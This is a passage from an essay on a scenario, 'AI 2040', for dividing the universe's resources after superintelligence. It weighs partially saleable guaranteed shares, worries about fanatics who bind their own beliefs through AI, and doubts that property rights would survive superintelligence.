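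One possible compromise is to let people sell only part of their guaranteed share. In the running example, suppose the losing side sells its entire 10 percent to the winner and spends the proceeds on things that do nothing for its moral view. The protection is gone, and the fallback is worth 50 again. If the rules let it sell only half, the correct view keeps at least 5 percent and the fallback is worth 59.9. This preserves three quarters of the protection and leaves half of the guaranteed resources free to trade.

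Some readers of *AI 2040* are more worried about the people who would keep their tickets. One is unconvinced that large parts of the universe should go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replies that mutual tolerance has worked better than most alternatives, including wars of religion, and doubts that dogmatic settlers would hold the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years. Another objection is that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that the practice would spread by imitation. The scenario reportedly bans slavery and torture, but a rule against binding one's own future beliefs would be much harder to write. Without such a rule, many owners could make themselves unable to learn, even if the division left them free to do so.

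One of the scenario's authors answers some of these worries by saying that AI might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of the problems, and that people should mostly leave them to it. The author also concedes that building such AI may be very difficult and may not happen by default. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen rejects the whole discussion and attributes the belief that property rights will survive superintelligence to "a huge lack of imagination". If Lermen is right, saleable shares, unsaleable shares and guaranteed minimums are all worthless. Anyone who expects owners to keep their galaxies needs a reason to think that whoever holds power will respect their claims.
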